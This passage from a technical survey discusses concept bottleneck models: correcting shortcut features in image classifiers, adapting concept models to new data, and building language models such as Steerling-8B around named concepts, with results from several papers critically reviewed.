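| Deletion and plain retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
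| ProtoPDebug | – | – | 71.6% | 52.4% |
| Reweighting only | 55.6% | 87.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| Augmentation only | 25.9% | 86.3% | 75.5% | 55.6% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Deletion alone damaged the post-hoc models and slightly improved PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net has 100 to 200 prototypes, while the post-hoc models use only about 10 to 30 concepts, so most of what they learned may depend on the shortcut. The small improvement agrees with *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, which reports that people could correct PIP-Net's reasoning about fractures and skin cancer just by switching off unwanted prototypes.

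Plain retraining undid some of the benefit of deletion in PIP-Net, as one would expect if other prototypes took over the background. CBDebug did best in three of the four columns. In the fourth, reweighting alone had a slightly higher average, but the difference means little because both results varied so much between sessions (CBDebug's 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16.2 points).

The post-hoc model's 26-point gain on Waterbirds is therefore large but uncertain, and it starts from a very poor model. After the repair, accuracy in its worst group is still only about the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two answers, though its average accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.6%. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy rose less, from 71.9% to 79.4%, but the resulting classifier is much more usable, and its average accuracy also rose slightly.

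ProtoPDebug did much worse here than in its original tests. This may be because PIP-Net is trained differently or because the model has so many prototypes, but the comparison doesn't show which.

The students' average agreement was 97.9% about PIP-Net's prototypes on Waterbirds, but only 51.4% about the post-hoc model's words. Disagreement over the words may explain some of the variation in the results, although retraining from a different starting point also contributes.

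### Backgrounds that return under other names

The post-hoc models show how a deleted shortcut comes back. These are their five most important concepts for each class on Waterbirds, before and after retraining.

| Class | Original model | Plain retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | hooked seabird beak, beach, harbor, lake, gull-like body | sea, gull-like body, water, hooked seabird beak, duck-like body | duck-like body, hooked seabird beak, orange wings, orange eyes, orange nape |
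| Landbird | olive crown, tree-clinging-like body, forest, olive upper tail, tree | olive upper tail, bamboo, green primary color, tree-clinging-like body, olive breast | olive upper tail, iridescent bill, blue upper tail, olive crown, hawk-like body |

Beach, harbor and lake are gone after plain retraining, but sea and water have replaced them, and bamboo has replaced forest and tree. The new concepts were in the model's concept bank from the start, but the penalty on large weights had kept the weights for most concepts at zero, so the original model could use "lake" without using "water". A user who sees only the concepts in use can't mark the ones that could replace them. They could delete sea, water and bamboo in a second round, but the bank also contains river, sand, palm, bush and many other kinds of scenery that could take their place.

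CBDebug avoids much of this substitution because it changes how much each image counts in retraining. A photograph of a waterbird on a lake counts for less whether the model labels the scene as lake, sea or water. Similarly, on MetaShift, plain retraining replaced "bookcase" with "bedroom" as evidence for a cat, while none of CBDebug's top five concepts was strongly linked to being indoors.

The list for CBDebug looks better, but the names come from CLIP, and the list alone doesn't show that the "orange nape" unit responds to napes. Three of the top five waterbird concepts involve the colour orange, so it would be worth checking whether their units all respond to the same orange thing.

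### Feedback from a language model

In a second experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo replaced the students. It received each concept's name and marked the concept as a shortcut if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the answer only because of the dataset. On Waterbirds, CBDebug reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% with this feedback, compared with 51.9% with the students' feedback. GPT-3.5-turbo saw only the names, so it could judge whether a concept should matter but not whether the unit matched its name.

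Automation let the researchers test more datasets, including CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The task there was to tell blonde hair from dark hair, and the shortcut was gender.

| CelebA | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2% | 8.7% |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Deletion and plain retraining | 79.9% | 22.2% |
| Reweighting only | 73.9% | 53.3% |
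| CBDebug | 68.7% | 51.3% |

CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by almost 43 points but lowered average accuracy by 7.5 points. Some loss is expected, because a shortcut that fits most people in the training data also helps with most people in the test data. But reweighting alone did better on both measures, so much of the loss came from augmentation, perhaps because the blended pictures look too little like real photographs of faces.

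Augmentation did more harm on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images with shortcuts such as rulers and ink markings. The original model had an AUC of 0.393, which is worse than guessing, and augmentation alone reduced it to 0.186. The full method reached 0.580 after the researchers made augmentation less frequent because generated pictures of concepts don't suit medical images well.

Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that the results vary a lot, especially for the post-hoc model, and that inaccurate or malicious feedback can cancel the gains. CBDebug also treats a concept as a shortcut for every class or for none. For example, a user can't mark snow as a shortcut for "wolf", for which it is poor evidence, without also marking it as one for "winter" scenes, for which it is good evidence. ProtoPDebug lets users choose separately for each class.

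### Choosing another last layer instead of retraining

A person inspecting a model has to wait for it to retrain after each change before deciding on the next. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish et al., 2025) avoids this wait by computing in advance which other versions of the last layer would perform almost as well. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose loss is below a chosen limit. The method keeps the encoder and the prototypes fixed and lets each prototype count only towards its own class, so a model with ten prototypes for each of 200 species has 2,000 weights in its last layer.

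Let $w^*$ be the best weights, $\ell^*$ their loss on the training set, $\theta$ the highest acceptable loss, and $H$ the Hessian at $w^*$. The loss of a linear layer is convex, so near its lowest point it is roughly a bowl with a curvature given by $H$. The acceptable weights then form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball around $w^*$:

$$(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*)\;\le\;2\,(\theta-\ell^*)$$

To delete prototype $j$, the program keeps only the slice of the ellipsoid where $w_j=0$. Minimising the loss within that slice gives the smallest possible increase,

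$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}}$$

and the deletion is allowed if this is no more than $\theta-\ell^*$. The denominator is large when other prototypes can do the same job, in which case the increase is small and their weights adjust to compensate. In one of the researchers' examples, deleting a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' rescaling would have raised all the remaining weights by the same factor, without checking which of them could replace the missing evidence.

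Building the set took less than 20 minutes in each of 18 tests, and each deletion then took at most a few seconds. To test the method with people, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species and asked 31 online participants to remove every prototype that matched only a square. On average, each participant removed about 81 prototypes in 33.6 minutes. The researchers then applied the same deletions with other methods.

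| | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | under 0.1 minutes | −6.4 points |
| Deletion and refitting of the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Choosing from the set | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

The standard deviation around ProtoPDebug's average was 10.4 points, so some users would have ended up with a much worse model. Refitting gave almost the same accuracy as choosing from the set, but this version only penalised the weights of deleted prototypes, so some deleted prototypes stayed in use. A stricter version that excluded them completely also maintained accuracy in a separate test with random deletions, but it took much longer than choosing from the set.

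The set can also show that deleting a prototype would lower accuracy. In a skin-cancer classifier with 21 prototypes, the researchers found ten that focused on areas outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They deleted nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program reported that every acceptable model needed the tenth. When they removed it anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

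Donnelly and colleagues present this as protection against an unreasonable change. But accuracy would also fall if the prototype were a shortcut that worked on the test images. The limit $\theta$ applies to the loss on the training set, where shortcuts work, so the program is most likely to block a deletion when the model depends heavily on the shortcut. It may also allow a deletion because another prototype matches the same background. Telling these cases apart requires images in which the shortcut fails.

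If a user's deletions leave no acceptable model, the program can add new prototypes and recompute the set while keeping the user's earlier choices. The new prototypes come from random patches of the training images, so some will probably show background too, and the user has to review the new ones.

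## Moving a network to new data or a new task

The repairs so far keep the network's original task and much the same kind of data. Named units may also help when the task or the data changes. A new hospital may use a different X-ray machine, but arthritic knees there still have bone spurs, so a network that bases its answers on such concepts might need little new training. In the simplest case, it needs no new images.

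### Recognising a class from its description

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, built a program that could recognise animals missing from its training images. They trained one classifier for each attribute, such as "has stripes", on photographs of other animals. To add a new animal, a person only had to list its attributes. If $a^z_m$ is the listed value of attribute $m$ for class $z$, the score of that class for an image $x$ is

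$$\prod_m \frac{p(a^z_m \mid x)}{p(a^z_m)}$$

The numerator of each fraction is the attribute classifier's probability that the image has the listed value. The denominator is how common that value is in general, so a match on a rare value counts for more. The program picks the class with the highest score. In concept bottleneck terms, training produces the encoder and a person writes the label head.

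Suppose someone uses three units of the invented waterbird model to tell ducks, gulls and woodpeckers apart. They describe a duck as having webbed feet but neither a seabird beak nor a tree-clinging body. A gull has only webbed feet and a seabird beak, and a woodpecker has only the tree-clinging body. If all values are equally common, only the numerators matter. Bird A scores 0.8 for webbed feet, 0.4 for the beak and 0.1 for the body, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432 for the duck, 0.288 for the gull and 0.012 for the woodpecker. If a person corrects the beak score to 1, the gull's total rises to 0.72 and the duck's falls to zero.

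Lampert and colleagues used about 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes. They trained a program on 40 of the animals and tested it on the other ten, for which it had no training photographs. It was right 40.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but that is still a long way from a usable classifier. The method multiplies the attribute probabilities as if the attributes were independent, so it counts the same evidence twice when attributes are related. It also cannot tell apart two animals with identical attribute lists.

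### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

More often, the classes stay the same but the images change. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting birds of each CUB species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. An ordinary network got about 63% of the test images wrong, while their concept bottleneck models got just under 50% wrong. In training, the background predicted the species perfectly, but it predicted concepts such as black wings much less well, because many species on different backgrounds share them. Training the encoder to predict concepts therefore did less to make it rely on the background.

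Concept labels can also make up for a shortage of images, as in the knee X-ray test, because ten labels per image give the encoder more to learn from than the grade alone.

Concept models are less protected against new backgrounds when the background also predicts the concepts. In the Waterbirds training set, nearly every bird with webbed feet is over water, so an encoder can use water to predict webbed feet. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that the accuracy of concept models fell from about 80% on familiar backgrounds to about 66% when the backgrounds changed.

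### Three ways to fail on new data

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, examine what goes wrong in models like the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which read their concepts from a large pretrained network such as CLIP. If $\phi(x)$ is the network's embedding of an image, the rows of $C$ are the concept directions, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the label head, the model computes

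$$f(x) = W\,C\,\phi(x) + b$$

A concept's score can change even when the concept is still present in the image. A duck in a blurred photograph still has webbed feet, but the blur changes the embedding and may lower the score. Choi and colleagues call noise, blur and similar changes low-level shifts.

In a concept-level shift, the concepts themselves occur with different frequencies or in new combinations, and the head may fail even if every score is right. For example, the waterbird model misclassifies a landbird on a lake.

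The third possibility is that the concepts are not enough for the task on the new data, whatever the head does with them. Choi and colleagues call a concept set complete if some head $g$ gives the same distribution of answers on old and new data:

$$P_{\text{old}}\big[g(C\phi(x))\big] = P_{\text{new}}\big[g(C\phi(x))\big]$$

Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet, because a head that always answers "landbird" gives the same answers everywhere. The answers also have to be right. A stricter measure is the lowest total error that any single head can achieve on the two datasets:

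$$\eta = \min_g \big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(g) + \epsilon_{\text{new}}(g)\big]$$

A set is complete in this sense if $\eta$ is zero. Suppose a model has units only for water and land, and every bird matches its background in the old data but none does in the new data. Any rule that correctly classifies the birds on a given background in the old data then misclassifies those on the same background in the new data. With equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, $\eta$ is 1, so every head averages 50% accuracy over the two datasets, the same as guessing. Adding a reliable unit for webbed feet could bring $\eta$ close to zero.

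### A remedy for each failure

Choi and colleagues propose CONDA, which addresses each failure with a separate step. It realigns the concept directions, refits the head and adds new concepts. It uses unlabelled images from the new setting and leaves the pretrained network unchanged.

The new images have no labels, so CONDA gets provisional ones, called pseudo-labels, from two opaque classifiers built on the same network. The zero-shot classifier picks the class whose name best matches the image. The linear probe is a linear layer trained on the old data to predict the class directly from the embedding. CONDA treats the more confident classifier's prediction as the correct label, $\hat y$.

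To realign the directions, CONDA needs the average $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the concept scores of each class $y$ in the old data, though not the old images. The distance between a new image's scores and those of class $y$ is

$$D_y(x) = \big(C\phi(x)-\mu_y\big)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} \big(C\phi(x)-\mu_y\big)$$

This measure gives less weight to differences that were common within the class. CONDA then adjusts $C$ to minimise

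$$\operatorname{mean}_x\,\log\frac{D_{\hat y}(x)}{\operatorname{mean}_{y\neq\hat y} D_y(x)} \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert C-C_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards scores that are close to those of the image's supposed class and far from those of other classes. The second term keeps the concept directions near their original positions.

Next, CONDA fixes the directions and refits the head by minimising

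$$-\operatorname{mean}_x \log p_{\hat y}(x) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\,L_{\text{sparse}}(W)$$

where $p_{\hat y}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the pseudo-label, and $L_{\text{sparse}}$ is the post-hoc model's penalty on large weights.

The last step adds a few new directions $\tilde C$, usually five, with their own weights. They start at random, and CONDA fits them by minimising

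$$-\operatorname{mean}_x \log p_{\hat y}(x) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,L_{\text{sim}}(\tilde C) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{coh}}\,L_{\text{coh}}(\tilde C)$$

$L_{\text{sim}}$ is large when a new direction resembles an existing direction or another new one. $L_{\text{coh}}$ is large when the images that score highest on a new direction lie close to it, which should make the direction easier to name. A program then looks for a caption whose match with the images closely follows their scores on the new direction.

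CONDA processes the new images in batches. For each batch, it trains each part for 20 to 50 steps, classifies the images, and carries the adapted weights over to the next batch. On Waterbirds, this took about 0.2 seconds per batch of 32 images.

### What the adaptation gained and lost

Choi and colleagues tested CONDA on three kinds of concept model: the post-hoc model, one with concepts that a program had optimised for accuracy, and one with concepts proposed by GPT-3. The new data were corrupted versions of CIFAR images, Waterbirds with every background reversed, MetaShift cats and dogs near shelves instead of the furniture or bicycles from training, and tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17). The table gives accuracy on the new data, averaged over classes, before and after adaptation.

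| | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc | Optimised concepts | GPT-3 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.68% | 84.11% | 82.61 → 84.38% | 89.76 → 85.14% | 81.22 → 84.56% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.90% | 55.30% | 51.53 → 53.88% | 72.33 → 70.82% | 52.16 → 54.79% |
| Waterbirds | 61.06% | 54.10% | 32.03 → 60.69% | 45.03 → 61.11% | 46.18 → 62.71% |
| MetaShift | 94.65% | 80.39% | 84.45 → 93.69% | 90.53 → 93.81% | 83.72 → 93.90% |
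| Camelyon17 | 84.55% | 93.69% | 89.71 → 91.20% | 95.01 → 92.54% | 91.75 → 93.16% |

Adaptation improved the concept model in the 12 of 15 cases where it was less accurate than the better of the two opaque classifiers, and made it worse in the three where it was more accurate. One would expect this from a model that learns to copy those classifiers' answers. Anyone deciding whether to use CONDA therefore needs to know which model is more accurate on the new data, and finding out usually requires some labels.

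The largest gain, almost 29 points for the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, brought the model level with the zero-shot classifier. But its accuracy of 60.69% after the gain is not much better than guessing between two classes, and accuracy on the worse class was only 43.01%. Choi and colleagues call the 43.01% figure "worst-group" accuracy, though they define a group as a class. In their new Waterbirds data, each class appears only on the background that doesn't match it, so each class is a single group and the figure covers only two of the four groups in the usual test.

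Judging by the adapted weights, this gain seems to have come partly from reversing the shortcut. Before adaptation, land concepts counted towards "landbird" and water concepts towards "waterbird". Afterwards, land concepts also counted towards "waterbird". This helps on the new data, where every waterbird is on land, but it could hurt the model on the original photographs. The reported accuracies after adaptation cover only the new data. The original concept set had no concepts for the bird itself, so the head had little besides the background to use. The step that adds concepts addresses this more directly, as three of its five new directions received the captions "feathers", "wings" and "beak".

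Poor pseudo-labels can make a model much less accurate. On MetaShift images with heavy noise, the zero-shot classifier was right only 70.5% of the time, and realigning the directions and refitting the head lowered the post-hoc model's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%. For the main CIFAR tests, the researchers used the second of five corruption levels because the strongest made the pretrained network too inaccurate to supply labels.

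Using the true labels as pseudo-labels raised the post-hoc model's accuracy on Waterbirds to 95.39%. This is an upper bound, because CONDA classifies the same images it has just adapted to, and here it had trained on their correct labels. With true labels, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images reached 97.31%, compared with 65.98% for the unadapted model on clean images. A more practical method, which refines the pseudo-labels by comparing similar images, gained almost 6 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 but only 2 on Waterbirds.

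### Adapting one part or all of them

How much each of the three steps helped depended on the dataset. On corrupted images, realigning the directions alone worked better than all three steps together, and the hospital slides showed the same trend. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, realigning had little effect, and refitting the head alone did about as well as the full method or better. Adding concepts after the other two steps gave small gains, such as from 93.96% to 94.57% on MetaShift.

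This agrees with *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which studied ordinary networks and small sets of new labelled images. Training only some of the layers matched or outperformed training all of them, and the best layers to train depended on what had changed. Training only the first few layers worked best for corrupted images, and training the last ones worked best when the relationship between features and the answer had changed. Lee, Chen and colleagues propose that training more weights on a small dataset can erase useful things the network learned earlier.

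Choi and colleagues liken their concept directions to the first layer of a two-layer network and the label head to the second. The comparison is loose, because the concept directions come after a large frozen network, while the layers that Lee and colleagues trained to handle corrupted images were close to the pixels. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) also found that results depend on the type of shift. Methods that adjust only the layers that rescale a network's internal activity worked much better on corrupted images than on other changes, and no single kind of method was best everywhere.

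Named units could make it easier to choose what to adapt. Someone could label the concepts in a few dozen new images and compare the labels with the model's scores to see whether the scores or the head need work. If refitting the head on correct scores still leaves many errors, the concept set is probably incomplete. This test isn't possible in an ordinary network, so finding the right layers to adapt may take trial and error.

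### Matching concepts between old and new data

Xu and colleagues train with the old and new images together. The old images have labels for both the concepts and the answer, and the new ones have neither. Their method, CUDA, represents each concept with two lists of numbers, as a concept embedding model does. They prove a limit on the error in the new setting:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \epsilon^{c}_{\text{old}} + \tfrac12 d + \eta^{c} + R\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\lVert\hat c-c\rVert$$

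The terms on the right are the error on old data when the concepts are correct, a distance $d$ between the old and new embeddings, a version of $\eta$ computed from those embeddings, $\eta^{c}$, and a constant $R$ times the size of the concept errors on old data. CUDA's training reduces all of these except $\eta^{c}$, which nobody can measure without labels for the new images. If the concepts are incomplete, matching the embeddings more closely may not help.

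To reduce $d$, a second network called a discriminator tries to tell from an embedding whether the image is old or new. The encoder learns to make this difficult, while the model also learns the concepts and the answer from the old data. The model minimises

$$L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{concept}} - \lambda_d \min\{L_d,\tau\}$$

where $L_d$ is the discriminator's loss. If the discriminator can only guess, its loss is about 0.693. Setting the cap $\tau$ below this value means that the encoder gains nothing from making the old and new images completely indistinguishable. Some differences are real. If 19% of the old birds are brown but only 17% of the new ones are, forcing the scores to match would make some of them wrong.

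The table compares accuracy on new data. "Best opaque method" is the highest result among five ways of adapting ordinary networks.

| Old → new data | Concept bottleneck model | CUDA | Best opaque method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two classes | 74.8% | 92.9% | 56.0% |
| Waterbirds, 200 species | 63.9% | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| Handwritten digits → digits on colour backgrounds | 49.7% | 95.2% | 66.0% |
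| House numbers → handwritten digits | 65.0% | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Skin disease, light → medium skin | 72.4% | 78.9% | 76.3% |

The first two rows suggest that concept labels help most when there are few classes. With only two classes, an ordinary network can do well on the old data by using the background, but one that also has to predict beaks and wings must learn about the bird. Telling 200 species apart already requires learning about the bird, and on that task the best opaque method did better than CUDA.

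On the two-class task, CUDA's answer accuracy on the new data was 18 points higher than the ordinary concept bottleneck model's, but its concept accuracy was only about one point higher (94.6% versus 93.6%). More accurate concept scores therefore probably don't explain most of the gain. Much of it may come from the lists of numbers that CUDA's head receives, which can hold more information than the named scores. On the coloured digits, concept accuracy rose much more, from 86.3% to 98.5%.

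The skin results are harder to judge because the ordinary concept model had exactly the same accuracy in every run, which may mean it always predicted the most common diagnosis. If so, CUDA beat that trivial rule by about 6 points in the test shown, and by less than 2 when moving from medium to dark skin.

Xu and colleagues also ran CONDA on their data. It reached 70.2% on two-class Waterbirds but less than 1% on the 200 species, where the zero-shot classifier that helps supply its pseudo-labels was right only about 2% of the time. But on skin disease, CONDA fell to 13.1% even though the zero-shot classifier reached 69.8%, so weak pseudo-labels can't fully explain CONDA's low scores. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the settings may not have suited CONDA and Xu and colleagues developed a rival method.

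### Whether a unit keeps its meaning

Adapting a network to new data or a new task can improve its answers but make the names of its units wrong. Freezing the encoder and refitting only the head keeps each unit's response to any given image the same, but a name that fit the old data may still not fit the new data. For example, a "water" unit that actually responds to smooth blue areas may detect water well in photographs of lakes but also respond to swimming-pool tiles in the new images.

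Moving a concept's direction carries a greater risk. CONDA's realignment step moves the directions to bring each class's concept scores closer to those it had in the old data. This makes sense for blurred images, where the concepts are unchanged. But in Waterbirds, every waterbird is on water in the old data and on land in the new data. To give waterbirds their old scores, a "water background" unit would have to respond to the bird. The penalty on moving the directions limits this. When Choi and colleagues used the realignment step alone on Waterbirds with a weak penalty, accuracy on the worse class dropped almost to zero.

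Retraining the layers below a unit can change its meaning even if its direction stays fixed. Suppose that retraining rotates the embedding, so that $\phi(x)$ becomes $Q\phi(x)$. The old concept score was $\langle\phi(x),c\rangle$. To keep it, the direction would have to rotate too, because

$$\langle Q\phi(x),\,Qc\rangle = \langle\phi(x),\,c\rangle$$

while $\langle Q\phi(x),c\rangle$ is generally a different number. Accuracy would not reveal the problem if the later layers had also adapted. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, rotated a layer of AlexNet at random and retrained the layers above it. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained those layers without the rotation.

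Zhou and colleagues dissected a layer of 256 units before and after fine-tuning the network for a new task. When they moved a network from recognising objects to recognising scenes, 139 units kept their concept, and 135 did when they moved one from scenes to objects. Nearly half the concept labels were therefore out of date after retraining, although the network retrained on scenes was almost as accurate as one trained on scenes from the start.

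Most of the units that changed when the network moved from objects to scenes switched to a concept similar to their old one. Of the 117 that changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar kind of object. The other 8 showed no clear similarity. One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector after passing through "white" and "crystalline". Two other dog units became horse and cow units, probably because many of the new scenes were pastures and corrals.

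These counts may overstate the change somewhat, because dissection gives each unit only its best-matching name, and a small change in overlap can change that name. This training also included no objective for preserving the units' concepts. A concept loss on labelled new images would preserve them better but require more labelling. For directions that come from example images, it takes less work to run the same examples through the retrained network and compute the directions again.

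### Comparing two surveys of stars

Named concepts can also help people find out what has changed in the data. *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) tests this on stars whose brightness varies. The training data were 18,000 stars in six classes from the Gaia space telescope, and the new data were 1,200 stars from OGLE-IV, a survey that measures brightness through different filters. The model uses 12 concepts, such as the period of the variation and the star's colour. In the main version, the concept values come directly from the catalogue, so there is no encoder to train. This version classified 94.4% of Gaia stars correctly, compared with 99.8% for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

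Yin compared the two surveys one concept at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference, at any value, between the shares of stars below that value in the two surveys. It is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. It was below 0.2 for the period and for the skewness of the brightness measurements, but above 0.8 for the significance of the period and for the Stetson index, a measure of variability.

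At least one of the large differences arises mainly because the significance of the period was calculated differently for the two surveys. For OGLE, it comes from the probability that noise would produce such a strong signal. The Gaia catalogue lacks that probability, so Yin used a formula based on the uncertainty of the period. The Gaia data also lacked another concept, the fraction of the period in which the star gets brighter, so the model trained with a value of zero for every star. OGLE provides real values for this concept, but the model had no chance to learn how to use them.

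The Gaia values also contain a possible shortcut. Three of the six classes had no recorded uncertainty for the period, and every star in those classes received the same significance, 5.0. A classifier could use this value to separate them from the other three classes without learning anything about the stars. This named quantity therefore partly records which catalogue table a star came from, which weakens Yin's argument that restricting a model to named physical quantities guarantees that it can't rely on nonphysical shortcuts.

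This diagnosis doesn't depend on the bottleneck either, because the random forest takes the same 12 quantities as inputs and someone could compare their distributions in the same way. The bottleneck would add more in a model that computes its concepts from raw measurements. Yin built such a model, and it was right 92.9% of the time, but many of its units were inaccurate. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in a concept's true values that the unit predicts.

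| Concept | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Colour | 0.97 |
| Average brightness | 0.94 |
| Period | 0.83 |
| Amplitude of the variation | 0.67 |
| Significance of the period | 0.33 |
| A phase difference in the light curve | 0.04 |

The first three concepts were also among the encoder's inputs, so it only had to copy them. The phase unit barely tracks the phase even on Gaia stars, so we could learn very little about the phase from a change in the unit's score between surveys.

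A large statistic also doesn't show how much a concept harms the answers, since the head may hardly use it. Deciding what to fix first requires combining the size of each shift with that concept's effect on the classification. Remedies also differ by concept, and the significance of the period needs the same formula in both surveys. The colour that Gaia measures is undefined for OGLE stars, so the model has to do without it or use another concept instead.

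## Language models built with named concepts

The networks described so far choose one answer from a fairly short list, such as 200 bird species. A language model writes text by choosing a token (a word or piece of a word) from its whole vocabulary at every step. Steerling-8B, a language model with built-in named units, has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens.

A model may need only a few concepts, such as sport and business, to sort news articles by topic, but to write a sports report it also needs to represent which sport was played, who won and how formal the style should be. Some of the information it needs is hard to name. "They postponed the match" and "The match was postponed" express the same concepts in different words, so a head that received only the named concepts couldn't choose between them. A strict bottleneck of named concepts therefore almost never carries all the information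 needed to write text, and models that write text usually add units without names.

### Movie reviews, chatbots and proteins

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built bottlenecks for classification and text generation in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. For classification, ChatGPT proposed the concepts for each dataset, a program scored how well each training text matched them, and a linear head computed the answer from the concept layer. The researchers report accuracy competitive with ordinary classifiers. A user can remove a concept by switching off its unit. For text generation, they placed an unnamed layer beside the named one. Like any residual channel, this layer could undo edits to the named units, so they trained it so that a classifier could not recover the named concepts from it. Users could then steer the text by changing the named units, for example to make a chatbot's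 answers less harmful.

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail et al., 2025) applies the idea to proteins, which a model can treat as text written in amino acids. Named units stand for properties of the protein, and a linear head uses them, together with an unnamed part, to fill in masked amino acids. The researchers changed a property's score and measured that property in the proteins the model then generated. They report changes three times as large as those produced by the comparison methods, in models of up to 3 billion weights. Proteins suit this approach because a program can calculate some properties, such as how strongly a protein repels water, directly from the sequence. This provides labels and a way to check each edit, which are not available for a concept like "formal tone".

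### Labelling a trillion tokens

Ismail also co-founded Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B. The company announced the model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and explained the method in June in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) published an extended version in August. All the figures for Steerling below come from the company.

Guide Labs generated its list of concepts automatically because no existing list was broad enough for general text. A program split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and the language model Mistral-Small described each passage with free-form tags. This produced about 14 million different tags. Another program grouped them into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 that were incoherent, and merged near-duplicates. Mistral-Small named the clusters. The final list has 33,732 concepts, nearly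 all of which are topics, such as "infant feeding nutrition", and about 80 of which are tones. A smaller model learned to assign these labels and then labelled the whole training set, about 11 billion passages.

The labels became less accurate at each step. Mistral-Small, which had written the original tags, rated how well the labels fitted their passages on a scale from 1 to 5. The tags averaged 3.62, the concepts made from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels on new passages 2.94. The last figure matters most because Steerling learned from those labels. A 3 means the concept is moderately present. The company counts a 2 as a success, although the rater's instructions define it as a weak or tangential connection. People who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 higher than Mistral-Small did.

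### An exact split of each output

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It fills in a block of 64 masked positions, in any order, before moving to the next block. For each position, a network called a transformer computes a list of numbers, $h$. For each token $y$, the last layer of an ordinary language model multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching weight in a list $W_y$ and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely.

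Steerling divides $h$ into three parts before the last layer:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j$$

The score $k_i$ is the estimated probability that named concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is the direction in which that concept pushes $h$. The terms $u_j$ and $U_j$ play the same role for about 100,000 unnamed concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains of $h$ after subtracting the other two parts. Because the last layer is linear, each logit splits in the same way:

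$$\ell_y=\hat k^\top W_y+\hat u^\top W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y$$

The first term splits further into one contribution per named concept. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each position, which keeps the list short enough to read.

Suppose the token "goal" has a logit of 3.0, with 1.8 from a concept named "football", 0.9 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the residual. If someone renames "football" as "cooking", the numbers still add up to 3.0. The parts would add up to the logit even if all the scores and directions were random, because the residual makes up any difference. The split is exact by algebra, so it provides no evidence that the names are correct. As long as nobody edits the scores, the last layer receives the same $h$ as it would without the split.

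An edit also depends on keeping the residual fixed. If a program sets the football score to zero and leaves the residual unchanged, the logit of "goal" falls by exactly 1.8. If the program then recalculated the residual from the same $h$, the residual would grow by 1.8 and cancel the edit.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design in which the last layer received only the named and unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested removing the residual in a model with about 1 billion weights. Removing it makes the concepts account for the whole output by construction, but it reduced the model's capability so much that they kept the residual. To discourage the model from relying on it, they dropped it at random during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

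### Four losses and a schedule

Training adds four losses together:

| Loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Predicting the masked tokens |
| Concept | Scores that match the concept labels |
| Reconstruction | Unnamed concepts that capture what the named ones leave out |
| Independence | Unnamed concepts that don't repeat the named ones |

The labels apply to whole passages, but the model gives a score at every token. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage:

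$$k_c^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_{t}(1-k_{c,t})$$

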